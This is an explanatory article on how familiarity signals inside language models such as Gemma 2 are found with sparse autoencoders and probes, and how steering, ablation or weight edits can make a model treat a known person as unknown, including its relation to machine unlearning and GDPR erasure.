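# Suppressing entity-recognition features so that a language model treats a known person as unknown

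## What does it mean to make a model treat a known person as unknown?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions about many people, and they have internal signals that track whether a name is familiar. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, a chat model answers basketball. Suppose an engineer asks the same question but changes some numbers inside the model while it runs, and the model replies that it has no record of any Michael Jordan. The model is now treating a known person as unknown. Whether it has also forgotten him depends on what the engineer changed.

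*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that comes very close to making a model treat a known person as unknown. The researchers used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). They asked it about a well-known basketball player and pushed its internal state in a direction that normally accompanies unfamiliar names. The model declined to answer. This is one example, from a paper about hallucination (fluent answers that state false or made-up facts) rather than forgetting. Few experiments in this area try to make a model forget a person, so the claim that suppressing recognition amounts to forgetting is usually inferred from work with another aim.

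### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Michael Jordan" may take two tokens, and a rarer name may take five or six. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B), and each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

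Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head scores that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mixture of the information they hold. The MLP works on one position at a time, passing that position's vector through thousands of simple units called neurons and adding the result back to the vector. So if a name appears early in a question and the answer comes at the end, only attention heads can carry facts about the name to the answer.

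Developers train a chat model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning on conversations then teaches the model to answer questions, and sometimes to decline. Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which mentions training data that encourages refusals to reduce hallucination. Declining for lack of knowledge is called abstention, or "knowledge refusal" in Ferrando and colleagues' paper, and is different from refusing a harmful request. A base model has had no such fine-tuning and will usually supply a plausible birthplace for a person who does not exist.

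The numbers in a residual stream vector mean little one at a time. To make them readable, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token, $d_j$ is the direction of dictionary entry $j$, $a_j(x)$ is a number that gives how strongly that entry is present, and $b$ is a constant vector. Each entry is a latent, and $a_j(x)$ is its activation. A learned threshold sets weak activations to exactly zero. Training minimises

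$$\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

where $\mathrm{SAE}(x)$ is the reconstruction. The first term measures what the reconstruction misses, the second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each extra one. Under that pressure many latents come to respond to one recognisable thing. (Many, but not all. The approximation sign matters too, since the reconstruction generally leaves something out.) In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found one latent that fires on "Michael Jordan" and another that fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

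With a direction in hand, an engineer can interfere in two ways. Steering adds the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. Ablation removes a direction, a latent or a neuron from the computation, either by setting it to zero or by projecting it out, which means subtracting whatever part of the vector lies along $d$. Ablation can also be permanent. Ferrando and colleagues edited every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream,

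$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\mathsf{T}} d$$

(with $d$ a row vector of length one), after which no component of the model can write along $d$ at all.

Steering can push the vector as far along a direction as the engineer likes, including to values the model never reaches on ordinary prompts, whereas ablation only sets the component along that direction to zero. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model. To make the model treat Jordan as unknown, an engineer could steer towards the unknown-entity direction or ablate the known-entity one, but the two may not have the same effect.

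### How a model recalls a fact

In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Jordan is the entity, a named thing that the model can store facts about, and his sport is an attribute. The usual account of how the model gets from the entity to the attribute has three steps.

The token "Jordan" is ambiguous on its own, since it could refer to a country, a river or many different people. In the early layers, attention heads copy information from "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so the last token of the name, called the name token here, comes to represent the whole name.

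MLP layers then add attributes at the name token, such as basketball, Chicago, and perhaps a birth year. In this prompt, those attributes don't depend on the question, because "plays the sport of" comes after "Jordan" and a model of this kind can't use later words when it processes a token. In later layers, attention heads at the end of the prompt attend to the name token, select the attribute that fits "plays the sport of", and copy it to the position where the answer will appear.

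Ferrando and colleagues tested the first and last steps in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 using activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt about a known entity and on one about an unknown entity, copied an internal vector from the first run into the second, and measured how far the output moved back towards the right answer. They patched the residual stream and the outputs of attention heads, and found a circuit much like the one earlier work had described in other models. The evidence for the MLP step comes mainly from that earlier work, notably by Mor Geva and colleagues and by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023. All of these findings concern short prompts that name one entity and ask for one attribute. In a long conversation, the steps may well overlap or repeat.

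### Familiarity and the facts themselves

Models have a signal that Jordan is familiar, and it is separate from his attributes. None of the three steps requires this signal, since a model could in principle gather the name, look up the attributes and pass one along without representing whether the lookup had succeeded.

One can see this from what the latents respond to. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on LeBron James, on San Francisco, on the film *12 Angry Men* and on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Its direction is the same each time, and its activation is a single number. So it cannot hold the fact that James plays basketball or that San Francisco is in California. At most it can mark that there is something to recall. ("Known" has a rough working meaning here: Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, counted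 it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.)

It follows that suppressing the familiarity signal need not delete the attributes. Consider where "basketball" might still be after the model has replied that it has no record of Jordan:

- In the weights of the MLP layers, which steering does not touch.
- In the residual stream at the name token, if the MLP layers added it as usual and the later attention heads then failed to collect it. Ferrando and colleagues report that the unknown-entity direction does reduce the attention these heads pay to the entity.
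- At the answer position itself, if the fact arrived and the chat model produced an abstention anyway.

All three would give the same reply, so we can't tell them apart from the reply alone. Suppression need not delete the person's attributes, though a change early enough in the network might stop them from appearing at the name token. Even then, if the change was a steering vector, the weights that produced the attributes would still be there, and the attributes would return in the next run without steering.

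A model can also be made to treat a name as known when it has no facts about the person. When the same researchers asked the unaltered chat model about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, it declined to answer. When they steered it with the known-entity latent, it made up an answer. This suggests that if a method removes a model's facts about Jordan but leaves the familiarity signal intact, the model might invent a career for him.

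### What unlearning would require

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some target knowledge. The natural yardstick is therefore a model that really never learned it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the standard formal version. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set (the part to remove), and $A$ the training procedure. The original model is $A(D)$. The ideal result is $A(D \setminus S)$, a model trained from scratch on everything except $S$. Since retraining is expensive, an unlearning procedure $U$ tries to reach an equivalent model by editing the original. It succeeds, to within small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for every set $R$ of possible parameter values

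$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ near zero, nobody could tell from the weights which procedure had produced the model. Steering fails this test at once, because it leaves the weights of $A(D)$ exactly as they were.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that this definition describes "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, including what the model learned about it from examples outside the forget set. The difference is large for someone like Jordan, because a model retrained without a dozen biographies would still learn his sport from thousands of match reports. For a private person who appears in only three documents, removing those three achieves both untraining and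 unlearning.

They also point out that a model that has properly unlearned some material may still get part of it right, because it can generalise from the rest of its data. A model whose training data had never included a particular Norwegian name might still guess the bearer's nationality. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove that any of the forgotten material remained. The goal is to leave the model with no information about the person beyond what can be inferred from the name alone.

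In practice, nobody retrains a large model just for comparison, so researchers rely on less direct evidence.

The most obvious sign that a model treats a person as unknown is what it says about them. For Michael Jordan, a fair test would include direct questions about him, paraphrases of those questions, and versions in other languages. It would count abstentions separately from hallucinations, since a scorer who accepts any wrong answer will count an invented biography as forgetting. It would also include questions that omit his name, such as who led the Chicago Bulls to six championships. That question has no name token on which to suppress the features, so the method would probably fail there, though this is an inference from where the signal is located, not a reported result.

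Information about the person may also remain in the model's activations after the change. The common way to check is with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict an attribute from the residual stream. If a probe can still predict "basketball" from Jordan's name token, the attribute is still present, whatever the model replies. A probe's failure is weaker evidence that the attribute is absent, since a better probe might succeed.

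A third measure is whether the model still recognizes other people and things. The latents described above respond to players, cities, films and songs alike, so changing them indiscriminately could make the model treat every known entity as unknown. The hard cases are Jordan's team-mates and the people who share his name, including an actor and a well-known statistician.

The last is durability, meaning whether the knowledge comes back when someone rewords the question, turns the steering off, reverses it, or fine-tunes the model a little further. A model that never saw the facts would have to learn them from scratch.

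The importance of each measure depends on who holds the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers controls the steering, and may care mostly about what users see and whether other answers get worse. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a probe or remove the edit, so the second and fourth measures become much more important.

### The legal background

Much of the early interest in unlearning came from European privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) lets people demand erasure of their personal data in certain circumstances, with exceptions for purposes such as free expression. Article 5(1)(d) requires data controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data.

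The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, addresses anonymity in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to get personal data from its training set, whether by extraction or through queries. A reply of "no record" is relevant only to queries. Regulators decide case by case. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board adopted as a draft for consultation in July, would update the general test.

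The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two accuracy complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, was about a wrong birthday for noyb's founder, Max Schrems, who confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. noyb (2025) brought the second for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons. Both complaints went to the Irish regulator. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* page listed the first as pending after 19 months, and noyb listed the Holmen case as pending 20 months after filing.

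According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said in response to the birthday complaint that it could block certain prompts but not correct the data. ChatGPT no longer repeats the Holmen story, but noyb suspects the data behind it remain in current models' training data.

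## How does a model signal that a name is familiar?

To make a model treat Michael Jordan as unknown, an engineer first has to find what marks him as known inside the network. The network's internal quantities aren't labeled, so researchers compare names the model has facts about with names it has no facts about, and look for a quantity that differs between the two groups. Any such quantity is a familiarity signal. There are several kinds, and they may not all measure the same thing.

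### Searching for the latents

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Each entity had a few attributes, such as birthplace, birth date and teams for players, and director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast for films. They turned the attributes into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the model complete them. They then compared the completions with Wikidata using fuzzy string matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling.

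An entity then counted as known if the model got two or more of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got none right. The labels are therefore specific to each model, and a player could be known to Gemma 2 9B but unknown to Gemma 2 2B.

Next they ran the model on the prompts again and recorded every SAE latent, in every layer, at the name token. For latent $j$ in layer $l$, let $f^{\text{known}}_{l,j}$ be the share of known-entity prompts on which the latent is active at all, and $f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j}$ the same share for unknown entities. The separation score is the difference:

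$$s^{\text{known}}_{l,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{l,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j}$$

A latent that fires on 90 of 100 known players and 6 of 100 unknown ones scores $0.90 - 0.06 = 0.84$. A latent that fires on every name scores 0, as does one that never fires. The researchers searched for unknown-entity latents by swapping the two terms, which would give the first latent a score of $-0.84$. The score depends only on whether a latent fires, so a faint activation counts as much as a strong one.

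A latent could score well on players simply because it responds to famous athletes. To find one that marks familiarity in general, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for each entity type $t$, kept the lowest of the four, and picked the latent whose lowest score was highest:

$$\text{known-entity latent} = \underset{l,j}{\arg\max}\; \min_t\; s^{\text{known},t}_{l,j}$$

If the latent in the example scored 0.84 on players, 0.70 on films, 0.65 on songs and 0.30 on cities, its overall score would be 0.30, the lowest of the four, and it would rank below a latent that scored 0.50 on all four. The researchers also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, because such a latent probably responds to something more common than entity names.

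In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26 and then level off. The two selected latents come from that plateau. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, identify them as latent 7957 in layer 13 for known entities and latent 11898 in layer 15 for unknown ones, and also reproduced the separation. Ferrando and colleagues again found the most general latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs were built by a different group. A signal that depends on the outcome of a lookup could hardly appear much earlier, because the model must first gather the parts of the name at the name token.

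### Names from outside the dataset

The unknown-entity latent fires on names that nearly match real ones. Besides "Michael Joordan", Ferrando and colleagues list "20 Angry Men", a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" and a city called "Anthon". "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men" are spelled normally, so the latent can't be detecting only odd spellings. The researchers also looked at machine-written sentences about companies, landmarks and scientists, and about invented things such as "Quixium alloy". They judged the latents highly general, but these examples come without error rates.

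A better test used the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which the researchers give as the end of the models' training data. A working pair of latents should mark nearly all of them as unknown. The table shows how often each latent fired.

| Share of new songs on which | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the unknown-entity latent fired | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| the known-entity latent fired | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

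The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity latent was inactive on nearly half the songs in both Gemma models. In Gemma 2 2B the two figures add up to 59%, so at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent. Because both latents can be inactive at once, suppressing the known-entity latent on Jordan's name won't necessarily activate the unknown-entity latent. Some of the known-entity activations may come from titles the model had already seen, since new songs reuse old names and Ferrando and colleagues concede that a few titles may overlap with the training data.

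### Familiarity signals without an SAE

A latent depends on the SAE as well as on the model. Paulo and Belrose (2026), cited by Che and Li, found that retraining an SAE from a different random start can change its features. Signals of familiarity that can be measured without an SAE are therefore useful.

The simplest is a class-mean direction. Take the residual stream $x_i$ at the name token for a set $K$ of known entities and a set $U$ of unknown ones, average each set, and subtract:

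$$v = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} x_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} x_i$$

The product $v^{\mathsf{T}}x$ then gives a familiarity score for any new name. Che and Li built such directions in layer 15 of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on entities they had not used for fitting. A weakness of the method is that $v$ contains everything that differs on average between the groups. If more of the unknown players than the known ones have Lithuanian names, $v$ will partly represent whether a name is Lithuanian.

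Familiarity also comes in degrees, which a split into two groups hides. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a probe to predict how well a model would answer questions about an entity, before the model had written anything. They took 3,472 entities with about five questions each and measured the model's accuracy on every one. Then they gave the model only the words "This document describes" and the name, and read the residual stream at the name token in three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. They rescaled and averaged the three vectors into one vector $z$. The predicted accuracy is

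$$f(z) = \sigma(\theta \cdot z)$$

where $\theta$ is a list of learned weights, the same for every entity, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

The probe's predictions for entities it had not seen correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six older open models, including GPT-2 XL, two Llama 2 models and Vicuna 13B. Gottesman and Geva also trained similar probes on two of the models to predict what share of the claims in a model-written biography would be true, and got correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. So the name token holds some information about how much the model can recall, which the model computes before it processes any question. The probe might predict that a model will be right about Napoleon 55% of the time, but it can't identify which facts the model will get wrong, such as the military academy he attended.

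Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured something cruder: how widely activity spreads across the neurons of an MLP layer. Bielik is a family of Polish language models, and the study used four of them, from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$. The share of neuron $i$ in the total is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and two summary numbers describe how concentrated the shares are:

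$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

IPR is the inverse participation ratio, a measure from physics, and $S$ is the entropy of the neurons' shares of the activity. If four neurons are equally active, IPR is 0.25 and $S$ is $\log 4$. If one neuron has all the activity, IPR is 1 and $S$ is 0. Recalling a stored fact was expected to concentrate activity in a few neurons, and inventing one to spread it out. Computing these measures requires no training or labels, but Brzezinka used labels to choose the best layer and the better of the two measures.

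For each of four domains (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), Brzezinka used 42 famous entities, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 fabricated ones with plausible Polish names, such as "Roman Lewandowicz". The prompt asked who the person was and requested a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka took the main readings at the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the name, because a rare string can disturb the activations at the name token for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

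The better of the two dispersion measures reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every domain and every model, and a trained linear probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known entity gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fabricated one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Some of the measured performance comes from picking the best layer afterwards. When Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels and repeated the whole selection, chance alone could produce values around 0.70 to 0.74, still far below the real ones. On athletes, choosing the layer on half of the names and testing on the other half still gave 0.93 to 0.97 for dispersion.

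I would trust the existence of this signal more than its exact form, a reader might say, and the study supports that caution.

Brzezinka clipped the few extreme neuron activations at the 99th percentile and tested other cut-offs only in the smallest model. There, some layer separated the groups well at every cut-off, but entropy in layer 22, the best layer at the original setting, fell to chance when activations were clipped at the 95th percentile. Brzezinka also reported whichever of AUROC and $1 - \text{AUROC}$ was larger, so a high value shows that known and fabricated names differ, but does not by itself show that known names always produce the more concentrated activity.

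### Transfer between domains, and the wording of the prompt

If the signal reflects familiarity in general, a probe trained on writers should also work on cities. Brzezinka trained the linear probe on each of the four domains and tested it on the other three. Average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the model. Transfer among athletes, writers and musicians was nearly perfect, and the large drops all involved cities. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes.

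Cities also had a different prompt, because Polish uses *Kim jest* ("who is") for a person and *Czym jest* ("what is") for a place. The change in wording might have hurt the probe's performance, so Brzezinka reran cities and writers with a neutral opening, "What do you know about". Probes trained on writers then separated known from fabricated cities with an AUROC of 0.999 or better in all four models. Probes trained on cities and tested on writers reached 0.98 in the smallest model but only about 0.82 in the two largest.

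So wording explains the poor transfer to cities, but it doesn't fully explain the poor transfer from cities, where the original results were worst. Brzezinka suggests that probes fitted to places generalise less well because the representations of places are more tightly clustered, but did not test this.

### What the signal may track

All these methods find a quantity that separates two lists of names, but the lists differ in more than what the model can recall. Famous people also have more Wikipedia pages, more familiar names and more predictable spellings.

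The most natural rival explanation is that the signal reflects an entity's popularity. Gottesman and Geva compared their probe with the number of views of each entity's Wikipedia page, which correlated with question accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. This suggests that the name token holds something more specific than fame. However, the comparison somewhat understates how well popularity predicts accuracy, because a few pages with enormous view counts can weaken a correlation. Using the logarithm of the view count raised the correlation for Vicuna's biographies to 0.65, against 0.66 for the probe. The probe kept its lead in every other setting. Page views are also only a proxy for how often a name appeared in the training data, which none of these studies measured.

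Spelling and fabrication are easier to rule out as the main cause. Every entity in the dataset of Ferrando and colleagues has a Wikidata entry, so they selected the unknown-entity latent for its response to real but obscure names, though it also responds to invented ones. Brzezinka's dispersion measures separated famous from obscure real athletes at 0.97 to 1.00, as well as they separated famous from fabricated ones. But they also separated obscure from fabricated athletes at 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should know almost nothing about either group. Some of the signal in the main comparison may therefore come from the invented strings themselves. The number of tokens in a name was enough on its own to separate famous from fabricated athletes at 0.61 to 0.68.

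Ferrando and colleagues also considered whether the latents simply track how predictable a token is. After "LeBron", "James" is easy to predict, while the second half of an obscure name is not. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between the latents and the probability of the token: 0.067 for the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B and 0.000 for the unknown-entity one. The known-entity figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because that latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and something so rare can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies over all of them. If token probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the latent fired at constant strength on only the most predictable tokens, the correlation would still be only about 0.13, twice the measured value. The latent's rarity is a better argument against the predictability explanation, because easily predicted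 tokens are common in ordinary text and the latent is off on nearly all of them.

The remaining interpretation is recall ability, which Ferrando and colleagues favour. The best evidence for it comes from changing what a model knows. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. Accuracy on the entity rose by 0.16 on average and the probe's prediction rose by 0.18, although the entity's popularity and the spelling of its name had not changed.

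Fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on questions about other entities, but the probe's predictions barely changed. Across 85 entities, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while predicted accuracy went from 0.46 to 0.49. When Gottesman and Geva copied the internal vectors from a middle layer into the model's second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The information was still present at the name, but the later layers had stopped passing it on. At least for this probe, then, the signal tracks the information a model holds about an entity more closely than its accuracy on questions about that entity.

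A model can also have information about an entity and still be wrong about it. In Brzezinka's study, the smallest Bielik model separated famous from fabricated athletes with a score of 0.95, but it did not give five fully correct answers out of five for any of the 42 famous ones. The largest model did so for 19. Under a more lenient rubric, the counts were 6 and 33. Another language model, Claude, graded the answers, and the strict rubric also failed some of them for being cut short. Small models typically identified the athlete and then added championships the athlete never won. Within the famous group, dispersion did not reliably separate correct answers from hallucinations.

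The signal also doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer questions about unfamiliar names. The Bielik models refused in 2 of 2,520 answers about athletes, most of whom were obscure or did not exist. Asking for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma-4-12B, with the same prompts, refused in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the fabricated ones and 7 of the famous ones.

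### What the labelling rule gets wrong

Errors in the labels used to find the latents limit how reliable the latents can be. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a label can be wrong because a model may correctly guess attributes of an unfamiliar entity, or may fail on the few attributes they chose for a familiar one.

Guessing probably affects some entity types more than others. If a model guessed each attribute correctly one time in five, independently, it would have about a 10% chance of two or more lucky guesses for a player, with three attributes, and about a 34% chance for a film, with six. The true rates must vary a lot (a genre is easy to guess and a birth date almost impossible), but films can reach a fixed threshold of two by luck more easily. A single lucky guess removes an unknown entity from the data, so the unknown group will contain too few names that hint at an attribute,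 such as a city with an obviously French name.

The rule also leaves out people about whom the model gets only some attributes right. A private person who appears on three web pages could easily fall into this group, between Jordan, who is clearly known, and Wilson Brown, the invented player from the steering experiment, who is clearly unknown. The researchers discarded these intermediate cases, so how the latents respond to them is an open question. It matters because private people are among those most likely to ask for erasure.

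### A general signal

None of these signals represents a single person. For the latents, this follows from the selection rule. A latent that fired only on Michael Jordan would have a separation score of 0.001 among 1,000 known players and 0 on cities, films and songs, so its worst score would be 0 and the search would not select it. The same dictionaries may contain latents for individual people, but this method could not have found them. Entity cells, which are single neurons that respond to one entity, were found with a different kind of search.

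The other signals are general too. Gottesman and Geva use one set of weights for every entity, a class-mean direction averages over hundreds of names, and Brzezinka's probes transfer from athletes to musicians. An engineer who wants to use any of these signals to suppress recognition of only Jordan has to choose the prompts and tokens where the change applies.

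## How are the signals changed, and what happens next?

An engineer can change a familiarity signal by adding a direction to the residual stream, lowering a latent's activation, projecting a direction out, or rewriting the weights so that no layer can produce the direction. The result depends on both the signal and the edit. For example, adding the unknown-entity direction makes the model treat a known person as unknown, and removing it makes the model answer more often.

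### Adding a direction

A small example shows what steering does when it adds $\alpha d$ to the residual stream $x$. Real vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, but suppose they had two, with $x = (5, 0)$ at the name token and an unknown-entity direction $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length one. The part of $x$ that lies along $d$ is $5 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 3$. The rest is $x - 3d = (3.2, -2.4)$, which has length 4 and stands in for everything else at that token, including the person's attributes. With $\alpha = 10$, twice the length of $x$,

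$$x^{\text{new}} = (5, 0) + 10\,(0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8)$$

The part along $d$ is now $11 \times 0.6 + 8 \times 0.8 = 13$, and the rest is still $(3.2, -2.4)$, so the addition hasn't removed anything.

Steering can still weaken the other signals in the residual stream, because Gemma rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer. In the example, the attributes' part was 4 out of a total length of 5, or 80%. After steering, it is 4 out of about 13.6, or 29%. A large enough push in any direction would do this, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with random directions.

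An SAE computes a latent with one set of weights, $w$, and writes it back with another, $d$. Before the threshold, the latent's value is $p(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant, so adding $\alpha d$ to $x$ raises that value by $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)$, not by $\alpha$. Che and Li measured $w \cdot d$ at about 0.28 for the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B. Steering with $\alpha = 400$ therefore raises the value by about 113, still far more than the latent reaches on ordinary prompts.

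### Lowering the known-entity latent

An SAE represents the residual stream as a sum of terms $a_j(x)\,d_j$, so the obvious way to switch off latent $j$ is to subtract its term. More generally, an engineer can move the latent from its current activation to a chosen value $a^*$:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \bigl(a^* - a_j(x)\bigr)\,d_j$$

Setting $a^* = 0$ gives $x - a_j(x)\,d_j$, which is a much gentler edit than steering because it subtracts only that latent's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction.

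But the mismatch between reading and writing weights matters here too. Suppose the known-entity latent had an activation of 20 and the same ratio of 0.28. Subtracting $20\,d_j$ would lower the reading by only about 5.6, so an SAE run on the edited vector would still report the latent as active, at about 14. To bring the reading down to zero, the engineer would have to subtract about $71\,d_j$. Che and Li correct for this by dividing the requested change by the measured ratio $g$:

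$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \frac{z^* - p(x)}{g}\,d_j$$

where $z^*$ is the reading they want. "Zeroing the latent" can therefore mean two edits that differ in size by a factor of three or four. Neither is obviously the right one, because the later layers read the residual stream and have no access to the SAE.

Either way, the edit changes only one latent. Ferrando and colleagues found several latents in the middle layers that separate known from unknown names, so zeroing the best one leaves the others active.

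### Projecting a direction out

Projection removes whatever part of the vector lies along $d$, whichever latents put it there:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x - (d \cdot x)\,d$$

In the two-number example, that gives $(5, 0) - 3\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, -2.4)$. The part along $d$ is now zero and the rest is unchanged.

Zero isn't necessarily what an unfamiliar name would produce, however. Suppose known names score 50 on average along a class-mean direction and unknown names score 40. Projection would take a known name to 0, far from both groups. An engineer who wanted the name to resemble an unknown one would set the score to 40, which Che and Li do with

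$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \frac{(q^* - v^{\mathsf{T}} x)\,v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

where $v$ is the direction, of any length, and $q^*$ is the chosen score. Plain projection is the special case $q^* = 0$.

A later layer can also write a direction back after it has been removed. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which concerns a different behaviour in an 80-layer model, takes a direction fitted at layer 40 and projects it out at all 80 layers. As a control, it also projects out a random direction. This changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour remained. A change in wording is therefore weak evidence that an edit targets the right direction.

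Che and Li measured how the effect of an intervention depends on the number of layers and tokens it covers, using a direction that affects whether Gemma 2 2B refuses when a prompt tells it to. Setting the score along that direction to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while projecting the direction out at every layer and every token lowered them by 45 points. This suggests that removing the known-entity direction only at the name token, in one layer, would have little effect, although the direction they tested is not a familiarity signal.

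### Orthogonalising the weights

The permanent version of this removal replaces every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\mathsf{T}} d$. This applies the projection to each row of the matrix, so a row $(5, 0)$ becomes $(3.2, -2.4)$, just as the residual stream vector did. To see why it works, let $h$ be the activations that a component multiplies by $W$. What it now writes along $d$ is

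$$h W^{\text{new}} d^{\mathsf{T}} = h W d^{\mathsf{T}} - h W d^{\mathsf{T}} (d d^{\mathsf{T}}) = 0$$

because $d d^{\mathsf{T}} = 1$. If the engineer edits every such matrix, including the one that turns tokens into their initial vectors, the residual stream never contains anything along $d$.

The result is much like projecting at every layer and token, except that it needs no extra code while the model runs and is included in any copy of the weights. It also applies to every prompt, no matter who the prompt is about.

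### Which edits would hide a person?

The phrase "suppressing entity-recognition features" is ambiguous because these features include one latent for known entities and another for unknown ones. Suppressing the known-entity latent should make the model treat Jordan as unknown, but suppressing the unknown-entity latent removes a signal that leads the model to abstain.

| Edit | Expected effect on a known person | Did Ferrando and colleagues test abstention under it? |
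|---|---|---|
| Add the unknown-entity direction | The model abstains more | Yes, mainly on unknown entities |
| Lower or zero the known-entity latent | The model abstains more | No |
| Project the known-entity direction out, in the residual stream or the weights | The model abstains more | No |
| Add the known-entity direction | The model answers more | Yes |
| Project the unknown-entity direction out of the weights | The model answers more | Yes |

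The experiment's only permanent edit orthogonalises the weights against the unknown-entity direction, so it is no use for making the model treat a known person as unknown. Orthogonalising them against the known-entity direction would be the natural candidate for a lasting edit, but Ferrando and colleagues tried neither that nor lowering the known-entity latent. Che and Li later lowered the latent, using values taken from ordinary prompts, and saw little effect on abstention.

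The untested edits may not work even though addition does, because both latents can be inactive on the same name. Whether a model abstains might depend only on whether the unknown-entity latent is active, or only on whether the known-entity latent is inactive.

### The steering experiment

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and tested them in the chat version. They turned their unfinished sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and sampled 100 questions about unknown entities for the test. They then added the latent's direction at the name token and at the end-of-instruction tokens, which are the fixed markers between the user's question and the model's answer.

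They used separate validation data to choose values of $\alpha$ from 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector in the relevant layers. They counted abstentions by searching the replies for stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information.

The unaltered model abstained on some questions of each type (players, films, cities and songs). Adding the unknown-entity direction made it abstain on nearly all questions of every type. Adding the known-entity direction slightly lowered abstention, and orthogonalising the weights against the unknown-entity direction lowered it a lot. For comparison, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength, and plotted the average and spread.

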